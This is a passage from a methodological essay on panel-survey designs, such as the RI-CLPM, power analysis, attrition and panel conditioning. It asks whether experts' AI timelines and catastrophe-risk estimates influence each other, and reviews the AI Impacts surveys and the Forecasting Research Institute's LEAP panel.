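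The first change is nearly 60 times as large as the second. Log-odds are useful for studying how people respond to evidence because, by Bayes' rule, the same evidence should shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount. For example, evidence that is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't should move one person from 0.1% to 1% and another from 50% to 91%. In percentage points, the second person would seem to have reacted about 45 times as strongly.

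But log-odds also magnify careless answers at the bottom of the scale. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely might write 0.1% one year and 1% the next without having thought about it again. In log-odds, that is a change of 2.31, while a considered move from 20% to 40% is a change of only 0.98. Reporting results on both scales would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

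Answers of exactly zero have no log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of forecasts in a 2022 tournament on existential risks were zero, depending on the risk. At least two thirds of the zeros came from superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all as misunderstandings of probability.

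The author of that analysis left the zeros out when combining forecasts. In a panel, this would remove some of the most sceptical respondents. Replacing each zero with a small number keeps them, but the choice of number then determines how much they seem to change. For a respondent who answers 0% and then 1%:

| Replacement for zero | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 4.6 |
| 0.0001% | 9.2 |

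With the smallest replacement, this one respondent would add as much to the sum of squared changes as 340 people whose log-odds each changed by 0.5. An analyst could instead treat zero as "less than 0.5%", which is probably what many respondents mean by it, and use a method that accepts a range rather than an exact value.

### How the answer format changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates. Its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, describes what happened when the institute changed the way people could answer. In the first survey, respondents gave percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in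 the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answers were:

| Event before 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the risk from AI fell by a factor of 600,000 when the answer format changed. When answering in percentages, the public put the risk at about five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. With the new format, the public's estimate was less than a hundred-thousandth of that median. The fall is 13.3 in log-odds but slightly less than 2 in percentage points.

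The follow-up changed the examples as well as the format, so either could have caused the fall. A percentage scale may lead people to choose whole numbers and rarely consider anything under 1%. But reading about several very rare events may also push people towards a tiny probability. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing rare examples in percentages to one group and common examples in odds to another.

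It is unclear how far this applies to experts. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. A critic replied that the effect could be a hundred or a thousand times smaller than the one seen in the public and still matter a great deal. That seems right, and is a good reason to repeat the experiment with experts.

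The practical danger for a panel is changing the format between waves. Some people's answers would probably shift much more than others', and the RI-CLPM would treat those differences as departures from their usual beliefs. Keeping one format avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to what respondents believe, and many may have had no particular number in mind.

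### Do changes of opinion last?

To tell active updating from settled dispositions, Kiley and Vaisey tested which earlier answers best predict a later one. If people keep their changes, the latest answer is the best guide to the next. If they return to a baseline, every earlier answer is an equally good guide to it. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

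> Expected answer at wave 3 = constant + β × [φ × answer at wave 2 + (1 − φ) × answer at wave 1]

Here β measures how well a person's first two answers predict their third, and φ is the share of the weight that falls on the second answer. If people have settled dispositions, φ should be 0.5, while active updating pushes it towards 1. The data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which interviewed three panels between 2006 and 2014, each three times at two-year intervals.

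The test found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 items, about 40%. Most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. One item asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of those gave the new answer again at wave 3. If all the changes had been temporary, we would expect about 129 to have done so by chance. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people made a lasting change. A better estimate is 37, because only the people whose changes were temporary should split evenly between the old and new answers at wave 3, but that is still less than 2% of the sample.

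Measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. The correlations in Long's example give a φ of 0.59, but in Heise's model they come from people with no baseline, whose beliefs change slowly, and error makes up 30% of the variation in their answers. A φ just above 0.5 therefore suggests that little of the recorded change lasts, but it is weaker evidence that people return to a settled view.

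A high φ can also mislead. The highest was for confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. φ was 0.95 in the panel where Barack Obama became president between the first two waves, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within his presidency. The wording never changed, but people were judging a different administration. Questions about "the most advanced AI systems" have the same problem, since those systems are different every year.

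Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with models that use all three answers equally. Counting each item in each panel as a separate case, they found that settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items favoured updating in all three panels, and they were about habits or possessions rather than opinions (reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home). Vaisey and Kiley note that the stable part of an answer also includes any lasting bias in how a person responds. For example, someone who always reads "catastrophe" broadly would seem to have a settled disposition to worry.

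The main challenge came from Lersch, whose *Change in personal culture over the life course* used panels lasting 3 to 36 years and allowed each person's opinions to follow a straight-line trend. The model with this trend fitted best for 297 of 428 items, settled dispositions for 112, and active updating for none. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the two sides' results are closer than they seem. In Lersch's data, people changed by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how much people change instead of whether they do. In their analysis of 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, lasting change was common but generally small.

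Beliefs about AI are newer than most of these attitudes and may change more. All six of Kiley and Vaisey's items on gay rights showed updating, at a time when the issue was prominent and leading politicians were changing their positions. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that new issues, such as vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, may also produce more updating than familiar ones.

Even clear evidence of lasting change would not show what caused it, because these tests measure one belief at a time. Suppose Samir raises his risk estimate from 10% to 25% and keeps it there. He may have inferred the higher risk from a shorter timeline, read about an AI system that deceived its developers, or taken a job among people who worry about AI. His answers to the risk question would be the same in each case. The survey itself might even have changed his mind by making him think about the question, which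 Kiley and Vaisey would also count as updating.

People can also draw inferences that change their beliefs only temporarily. After an impressive product launch, Tess moves her expected date for advanced AI five years earlier, and the earlier date leads her to raise her risk estimate. By the next wave, her excitement has passed and both answers have returned to their original values. A test of either belief would suggest a stable view, even though she had inferred one from the other.

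## What would a panel need in order to tell the explanations apart?

Each explanation predicts a pattern in the answers, but some of the patterns overlap. The predictions below use soonness scores, so a higher number again means an earlier date for human-level AI:

| Case | Correlation between random intercepts | Correlated change within a wave | Cross-lagged effects | How long changes last | What the RI-CLPM can't separate it from |
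|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A disposition fixes levels** | Strongly positive | None, apart from shared news | Near zero in both directions | Answers soon return to each person's usual level | Inferences that people finished before the panel began |
| **People infer risk from timelines** | Positive if people also did this in the past | Positive if they infer quickly | Positive from soonness to risk, near zero in reverse | Risk estimates stay changed for as long as dates do | News that moves dates first and risk estimates later |
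| **People infer timelines from risk** | Positive or negative, depending on past inferences | Same sign as the inference, if it is quick | From risk to soonness: negative if danger suggests delay, otherwise positive. Near zero in reverse | Dates stay changed for as long as risk estimates do | News that moves risk estimates first and dates later |
| **A disposition governs reactions to news** | Positive if most news pushes the same way | Positive, and largest after big news | Positive, negative or zero, depending on the news | Both beliefs stay changed while the news stays on people's minds | Inference in either direction |

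More than one of these explanations can be true of the same people. A panel is most likely to separate a disposition that fixes people's levels from inferences they draw during the panel, because only the inferences should produce steady cross-lagged effects.

A disposition that governs reactions to news is easier to recognise in a longer panel, because three waves give only two intervals to compare. In the earlier example of an impressive release followed by an equally disappointing one, both cross-lagged effects were −0.33. If that panel continued for two more waves without major news, both effects would be 0, −0.33, 0 and 0 over the four intervals. If people were inferring risk from timelines, the effect from soonness to risk should be positive in all four intervals, whether the news was good or bad.

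### Questions, waves and records

The panel has to question the same people at least three times, and preferably five or more, because the RI-CLPM can't be identified with fewer than three waves. The organisers also need to keep a code that links each person's answers, because published medians don't show who changed.

Experts may not want their individual answers made public. Organisers could instead publish the averages, variances and covariances of the answers, which come to 65 numbers for two beliefs at five waves. Cao showed that the standard RI-CLPM uses only these numbers when everyone answers every wave. Outside researchers could fit the model to them, but they couldn't convert the risk estimates to log-odds or check whether a few extreme respondents were responsible for the result.

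Each wave should ask about both beliefs in the same questionnaire. If an annual panel asked for dates in January and risk estimates in March, fourteen months would separate a date from the following year's risk estimate, but only ten would separate a risk estimate from the following year's date. The two cross-lagged effects would cover different lengths of time, so comparing them would be unfair.

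The questions also have to stay the same from wave to wave. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (Dang and Ma, 2026) reviewed 186 psychological studies that used the model. Among 152 measures, such as single questions, that didn't suit formal tests of comparability, the studies reported consistent wording, scales or time frames for only 58%.

Time frames need particular care in AI surveys. A question about a catastrophe "in the next ten years" covers the period to 2036 if researchers ask it in 2026, but to 2039 if they ask it in 2029. A respondent who expects dangerous AI in 2037 could therefore raise her answer a lot without changing her mind. A fixed end date such as 2100 mostly avoids this, because the period shrinks only from 74 years to 71 between the two surveys.

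The best gap between waves depends on how quickly people draw inferences, which nobody knows for beliefs about AI. A panel could add a wave a month after one of its regular six-monthly waves. If timelines and risk estimates usually change together over six months but one tends to change first over a single month, the extra wave could show which one.

### How many people?

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, so researchers have to decide what size of effect they are looking for before they can calculate it. In *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects*, Orth, Meier and colleagues (2022) collected 1,028 standardised effects from the CLPM and 302 from the RI-CLPM in four fields of psychology. They propose calling an effect of 0.03 small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large, which are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the CLPM effects. The same percentiles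 for the RI-CLPM were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11. An effect of 0.10 is small by the usual standard for correlations, but it would be well above the median for both models.

These benchmarks describe what psychologists have published, which may have little to do with what matters for beliefs about AI. In the earlier example, people's departures had standard deviations of 5 years for dates and 4 percentage points for risk estimates. With a medium effect, someone whose date is five years earlier than usual would give a risk estimate 0.28 percentage points higher at the next wave, a difference few people would care about. If the same five years raised the estimate by 2 points, the standardised effect would be 0.5.

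Mulder used powRICLPM to find how many people a panel needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10:

| Share of variation that is stable | Four waves | Five waves |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 1,300 | About 1,100 |
| 50% | About 1,600 | About 1,400 |
| 70% | More than 2,000 | 1,600 or more |

With three waves, even 2,000 people were too few. Mulder calls these numbers lower bounds, because the simulated respondents made no errors and never missed a wave. But the analysis estimated a separate effect for each interval, and an effect is much easier to detect if it is assumed to be the same in every interval.

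Cao made that assumption and derived a formula for power. In one example with four waves, a stable share of 30% and a carry-over of 0.30, the standard error of a cross-lagged effect is √(0.75 ÷ number of people). About 590 people would then be enough to detect an effect of 0.10, less than half of Mulder's 1,300. Applying the formula to panels of three sizes gives:

| People | Power for 0.03 | Power for 0.07 | Power for 0.12 | Smallest effect with 80% power, four waves | Same, three waves |
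|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | 10% | 19% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 250 | 8% | 25% | 59% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 19% | 72% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The last column uses a factor of about 1.75, calculated from Cao's power figure for three waves, instead of 0.75. Adding a fourth wave therefore increases power as much as multiplying the number of people by 2.3. Cao found that using 1,200 questionnaires to survey 300 people four times gave 36% power to detect an effect of 0.08, while using them to survey 400 people three times gave 23%.

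A test at the usual 5% level gives a significant result one time in twenty even when there is no effect, so a panel of 60 is almost useless for small and medium effects. It could detect the inference only if it were strong enough that a date five years earlier than usual raised the next risk estimate by about 1.3 points or more. The smallest detectable rise would be about 0.6 points with 250 people and 0.3 with 1,000.

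Real panels would usually do worse than this. Among the studies in Dang and Ma's review that reported the stable share, it averaged 57.5%, nearly twice the share in Cao's example. In Dang and Ma's simulations, some panels of 10,000 people had less than 80% power to detect a medium effect when most of the variation was stable. Careless answers also shrink the estimated effect. If they halve it, the panel needs about four times as many people for the same power.

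The numbers for 60 people are especially uncertain. Cao checked the formula only on panels of 200 or more people. In the worst case, with 200 people and three waves, 22% of the simulated panels gave no usable estimates. Mulder warns that with fewer than 100 people the estimates may be biased as well as imprecise.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. In a four-wave panel of 60, an estimate has to reach about 0.22 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.07, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least three times the true effect. A non-significant result would leave a wide range of effect sizes plausible, because the 95% confidence interval would extend 0.22 either side of the estimate. In Dang and Ma's review, 87% of the models had at least one non-significant cross-lagged effect, but researchers discussed low power for only 29% of those.

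### When people leave the panel

Attrition, the loss of respondents between waves, shrinks a panel and can change the apparent trend of opinion. In *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 workers from Chinese science museums every year from 2023 to 2026 about using generative AI in exhibits. Resistance dominated the first interviews but no longer did by 2025. One participant said in 2023 that museums should not integrate AI, but in 2025 called its contribution "undeniable".

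By 2026, four of the panel's 23 members had left, including both collection researchers, one of whom had been among the strongest opponents of AI. Meng and colleagues therefore warn that these departures may explain some of the apparent softening. They could still show that particular people had changed their stated views, because they recorded each person's position at each wave.

The museum panel lost about 6% of its members a year, which is a good result. At that rate, a panel of 60 AI experts would have about 50 left at the fourth annual wave. Even modest losses can change the average estimate. If 80 of 100 experts put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other 20 put it at 5%, the average is 17%. If those 20 leave, the average rises to 20% even though no one has changed their mind.

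Maximum likelihood can use the answers of people who left early, and it corrects for their departure if their earlier answers explain it, but it can't correct for a change the panel never recorded. Suppose Wes moves his date from 2035 to 2060, concludes a few months later that the risk is low, leaves AI safety for another job and ignores the next invitation. The panel has his later date but not his lower risk estimate. If many people leave in this way, the model will probably underestimate the cross-lagged effect of soonness on risk. This could easily happen in an AI panel, since three of the four people who left the museum panel did so because they had moved to careers outside the field. Organisers could reduce the problem by sending a final two-question survey to people who leave.

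### When the survey changes the answers

Panel conditioning is change caused by being surveyed. One of the clearest cases comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks about 1,300 Americans every month how much inflation they expect. Each person can take part for up to twelve months, and about 150 newcomers join each month. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, used these overlapping groups to separate the effect of repeated interviews from the effect of the news. People's inflation forecasts for the next year were 1.2 percentage points lower after one interview and 2.6 points lower by the twelfth.

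In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, newcomers to the survey expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while repeat participants expected 2.4%. Kim and Binder think the questions prompt people to pay attention to inflation between interviews. Consistent with this, repeat participants' forecasts followed the number of *New York Times* articles mentioning inflation more closely than newcomers' forecasts did.

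Gautier and Montornès (2025), in *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, used more than 950,000 answers from eleven countries and found a similar drop of about 2 points after twelve rounds. People also rounded less and expressed more certainty, but better forecasting could explain only about half of the drop. Some people seemed to be getting tired, and increasingly gave easy answers such as zero.

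Other panels show much less conditioning. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) found no evidence that repeated interviews with the center's panel of American adults had biased its estimates of news consumption, partisanship or voting, although joining the panel slightly increased voter registration. The difference may be that people already know which party they support, while many have never thought about next year's inflation rate. Consistent with this, Gautier and Montornès found no significant conditioning in households' expectations of their own income and spending.

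On this account, being surveyed could easily change the public's beliefs about AI timelines, since most people have never had to name a date. The beliefs of experts who forecast AI regularly should change less. But the survey could still lead experts to connect their dates with their risk estimates, much as McGuire's questionnaire made students' answers more consistent, and some of the inference the panel was meant to study would then be a result of the survey itself.

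The RI-CLPM removes conditioning only if conditioning changes everyone's answers by the same amount. But in the New York data, people who were less certain at first revised their forecasts more. Organisers can measure conditioning by recruiting some new people at every wave and comparing their answers with those of experienced members. The museum panel recruited no replacements, so Meng and colleagues could only suggest that annual interviews might have made participants notice AI more or rehearse a story about how they had changed.

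Analysts can also discard the first wave, because most of the drop in the New York survey came in the first two months, but they would then need an extra wave to replace it. Longer gaps between waves seem to help too, as Kim and Binder found smaller effects in a survey with a longer wait before the second interview. But with longer gaps, analysts would miss more of the inferences that people draw within weeks.

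### Giving some members information

Even a large panel that few people leave can't rule out the possibility that news moved one belief before the other. Researchers can address this by trying to change one belief themselves. Coibion (2025) describes how economists do this with inflation expectations. Households state their expectations, a random group receives some information, and then both groups answer again. A later wave measures what they did afterward. Coibion and two colleagues ran such a study inside a panel of about 80,000 households, roughly 20,000 of which answered each wave.

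An AI panel could do the same after its second wave. A random half of the members would see the median date given by a group of accurate forecasters, and the other half would read something unrelated to AI. Everyone would answer both questions again immediately and at the later waves. Because the assignment is random, the two halves should be alike on average in temperament, in the news they see and in how the survey affects them.

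Suppose the information leads people to give dates three years earlier than the comparison group, and risk estimates 0.6 points higher. That suggests that each year earlier raises the risk estimate by 0.2 points. If dates and risk estimates were linked only by a disposition that fixes the level of both, the information would change the dates but not the risk estimates. A third group could receive information about risk, to see whether their dates changed.

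Surveying people before and after an event gives much weaker evidence, because everyone who attends gets the same information and chose to be there. Before the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience put the risk at 50.5% on average, about three times the average among AI researchers.

Even with random assignment, researchers must assume, as with any instrument, that the information changes risk estimates only by changing timelines. But it may also make AI seem more powerful or alarm people. A disposition to react strongly to news could then change both beliefs, and the result would look as if people had inferred their risk estimates from their timelines.

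Researchers can partly check this, because the same information moves people's timelines in different directions. Suppose the forecasters' median is 2035. Uma moves her date from 2029 to 2031, and Viktor moves his from 2050 to 2044. If both infer risk from timelines at 0.2 points per year, Uma's estimate falls by 0.4 points and Viktor's rises by 1.2. If reading about AI just makes people anxious, both estimates rise. Researchers still need the comparison group, because people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time anyway. The check also can't rule out every other explanation, since Uma may conclude from the later date that AI is weaker than she thought and lower her risk estimate for that reason alone.

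The design also assumes that members don't pass the information on, which is doubtful in a field as small as AI safety, and that the information doesn't make one group more likely to leave the panel. It estimates the effect of only one reason for changing a date, learning that forecasters disagree.

The change in dates may also fade before slower inferences can follow. Kim and Binder cite experiments in which information about inflation had large immediate effects on households' expectations, but the effects faded very rapidly. The immediate questions would show whether the information had any effect, and the later waves whether that effect lasted. Repeating the information at each wave might make the change last longer.

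Finally, the experiment may need more people than the RI-CLPM does. Suppose, as before, that risk estimates vary around each person's usual level by 4 points. Suppose also that these departures don't carry over from one wave to the next, and that researchers compare wave 3 with the average of waves 1 and 2. With 250 people, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, giving the study 80% power only for differences of 1.7 points or more. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points would take about 2,100 people. If stronger information moved dates by nine years instead of three, the same inference would raise risk estimates by 1.8 points, and 250 people would be enough.

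## Which surveys have questioned the same AI experts more than once?

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. Further rounds followed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but most of the respondents were new. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses, and in a forum discussion Grace (2022) described the respondents as "a mostly-new set of humans". The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues.

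The series is therefore mainly a repeated cross-section. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the group's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The extra venues probably don't explain the drop in 2023, because that year's respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave very similar answers to the full sample. Opinion in the field probably did shift, but we can't tell from these figures whether most researchers moved their dates by about 13 years or a minority moved theirs by several decades.

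Between 2016 and 2022, the average probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, rose from 9% to 14%, while the expected date for AI hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people infer one belief from another, since those who became more worried may also have come to expect AI sooner, while others came to expect it later.

### The same researchers in 2016 and 2019

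Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, wrote to all 352 original respondents and received 84 replies. They could match the dates given in 49 of these to the same person's answers from 2016. These people saw the 2016 definition of human-level AI again, whereas new respondents in 2019 saw a revised one.

The matched group's date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date for the two full samples, calculated the same way, moved only from 2058 to 2060. The 14-year shift is not statistically significant (p = 0.10 on one of the main tests), which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of people. If the shift is real, individual researchers may have become more sceptical while newcomers with earlier dates kept the field's average steady.

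The shift also depends on how the survey asked the question. Of the 49 people, 27 gave the number of years until a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 22 gave the probability that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. Their median answers were:

| Question | People | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 27 | 47 years (2063) | 40 years (2059) |
| Probability within 20 years | 22 | 10% | 4% |
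| Probability within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |

The first group's median date moved slightly earlier. The second group became much more sceptical, even though the periods it was asked about now ended three years later, which should have raised the probabilities a little. Separate tests found a significant change only in the second group (p = 0.026), and that result just misses the 5% level after correcting for the two tests. The apparent move towards later dates therefore comes mostly from 22 people.

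Question format has a large effect in larger samples too. In 2023, people asked for probabilities at fixed years put a 50% chance of human-level AI 34 years away, while those asked for a year put it 17 years away. Wording has an even larger effect. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116 instead of 2047. A panel that changed the format or wording between waves could easily record a shift larger than the one from 2062 to 2076.

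Zhang and colleagues also matched 68 people's answers from 2016 and 2019 to a question about the long-run impact of human-level AI. Respondents divided 100% between five outcomes, from "extremely good" (scored 2) to "extremely bad" (scored −2). The average score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019, with a standard error of about 0.09 for the change, so the average is unlikely to have shifted by more than about 0.2 in either direction. However, a small change in score can hide a large change in worry about catastrophe. If someone raised her probability of "extremely bad" from 2% to 10% by taking eight percentage points from "more or less neutral", her score would fall by only 0.16.

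This small panel is unusual because the same people answered questions about both timelines and danger twice. Two waves are too few for the RI-CLPM, but an analyst could check whether the people who moved their dates later also became more optimistic. With 49 people, the correlation between the two changes would have to be about 0.39 for an 80% chance of detecting it. The correlation also wouldn't show which belief changed first.

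Only 14% of the people who replied in 2019 had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers with Asian degrees tend to expect human-level AI sooner, which may be why the matched group already gave a later date in 2016 than the full sample did.

AI Impacts planned another matched panel in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the same questions they had answered before. The survey report, by Zach Stein-Perlman and Katja Grace, describes this design but doesn't give the number of people matched or any shift in their answers.

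Anyone who answered in 2016, 2019 and 2022 would have given the three answers that the RI-CLPM requires. If the 49 responded again at the 2019 rate of 24%, there would be about 12 such people, and if half responded, about 25. Either number is far too small for the model. The rounds are also about three years apart, so the data would not show any inference whose effects fade within months. Anonymised answers from the 2022 survey are public, but outsiders could use them to study individual change only if the files contain a code linking each person's answers across rounds.

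### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a much larger attempt to follow the same experts over time. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and surveys its members roughly once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

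The organisers looked for experts policymakers were likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists and economists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, technical staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. They also asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. The main lists contained about 4,000 people, and 280 of them (7%) took part. The other experts presumably came through recommendations and smaller lists.

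Some kinds of expert were more likely to join than others. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting the answers to correct for such differences hardly changed the group's forecasts. The differences might matter more in a study of whether experts infer one belief from another. People in effective altruism often discuss how timelines affect risk, so a panel with many of them could make experts in general seem more likely to infer one from the other.

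LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and members of the public $8 per survey. It also awards prizes for accuracy, scored so that people do best by reporting what they believe. The prizes should discourage careless answers to questions that will be resolved soon, but they can't do much to improve forecasts about 2100. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

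The Forecasting Research Institute's separate report, *Wave 2* (2025), lists 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in the second wave. Murphy and colleagues say the number of experts fell by 23% between the first two waves and by 4% between the next two. The 23% figure is hard to reconcile with the count of 277, because the first wave had at most 339 experts, and 277 is only 18% below that. Either way, most of the early losses came right after the first survey, which is encouraging for a panel that needs to keep its members for years.

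The organisers also plan to show members how accurate their past forecasts were and how they compare with other people's. This may improve their forecasting, but it makes changes in their forecasts harder to interpret. A member who moves her predicted date towards the panel's median may have done so because she learned something about AI, or only because she saw that she was an outlier.

### One question asked twice

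Most LEAP waves have asked new questions:

| Wave | Dates | Main subject | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | General AI progress | None |
| 2 | August–September 2025 | AI in science | None |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | Adoption and social effects | None |
| 4 | November–December 2025 | AI research and development | None |
| 5–7 | Early 2026 | Security, the economy and robotics | None |
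| 8 | April–May 2026 | Timelines and long-term impact | AI's impact by 2040, from wave 1 |
| 9 | May–June 2026 | Catastrophe and other major risks | None reported |
| 10 | June–July 2026 | Benefits of AI | None reported |

Asking new questions lets LEAP cover more subjects, and some questions become outdated too quickly to repeat. In wave 4, for example, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a new OpenAI model scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

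The repeated question was about the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, a technology of the epoch, is comparable to the rise of humans. Members gave a probability that AI would reach each level by 2040, and the institute used these probabilities to calculate the average level each member expected.

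The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who completed both waves, about nine months apart. There were 264 matched experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

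Someone who moves ten percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 9 raises their expected level by 0.20. The expected level rose by more than one for 15% of participants, fell by more than one for 11%, and stayed within one level of the first answer for the other 74%. If these percentages describe the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, about 40 people made large moves upwards and 29 made large moves downwards. If large moves were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five.

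The average rise is more convincing. If individual changes follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, the percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. With 264 people, an average change of 0.20 would be several times its standard error. But 0.9 is more than four times the average rise among experts, so individual answers moved far more than the group averages suggest. Two answers per person aren't enough to tell how much of that movement reflects real changes in belief.

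The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters may have reacted more strongly to news during those nine months, or they may have read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them. An analyst who combined the two groups should give each its own average at every wave. Otherwise the superforecasters' extra rise would look like a departure from their usual level, and if they later raised their risk estimates more than the experts did, this could show up in the model as one belief influencing the other.

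### Timelines in one wave, catastrophe in the next

The repeated question is about how large AI's effects will be, not when human-level AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. A technology of the millennium could be wonderful or terrible, so people could raise their answers because they expect either. The answers are still a rough guide to timelines, since someone who expects human-level AI in 2035 should usually expect bigger effects by 2040 than someone who expects it in 2060.

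LEAP has asked more directly about dates and danger, but only once each. In wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform professionals near the top of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

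Wave 9 began eight days after wave 8 closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes its main question, which was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Members gave separate probabilities for a world where AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and one where it progresses rapidly. The median expert's answers were:

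| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers show that experts connect the speed of progress with danger when asked to in a survey. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is also the reasoning in the invented example of the researcher who moves her date from 2045 to 2032. The answers don't show whether experts revise their risk estimates on their own when their timelines change, because a question that puts the two scenarios side by side prompts people to make the connection.

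They do let researchers test whether an expert's beliefs change consistently. Suppose an expert's answers match the medians, with a 10% risk of catastrophe under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, and over the following year she moves 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid. By her own figures, her overall risk estimate for 2100 should rise by 0.20 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 percentage points. If LEAP later asked the same people for their probabilities of each kind of progress and of catastrophe overall, researchers could compare the predicted change with the actual one for each person. If this expert's risk estimate stayed the same, she either didn't follow her own reasoning or had changed her mind about how dangerous each scenario is, and repeating the conditional questions would show which.

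An analyst could already compare the AGI dates LEAP members gave in wave 8 with their catastrophe estimates from wave 9. This would give a correlation for a larger and more varied group than the 59 AI safety leaders, but still from a single occasion. Across LEAP's first three waves, the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely significant. If timelines and risk estimates cluster among LEAP's experts, their professions probably aren't the main reason.

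### The progress-scenario question

One wave 1 question shows how hard it is to keep a series consistent. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

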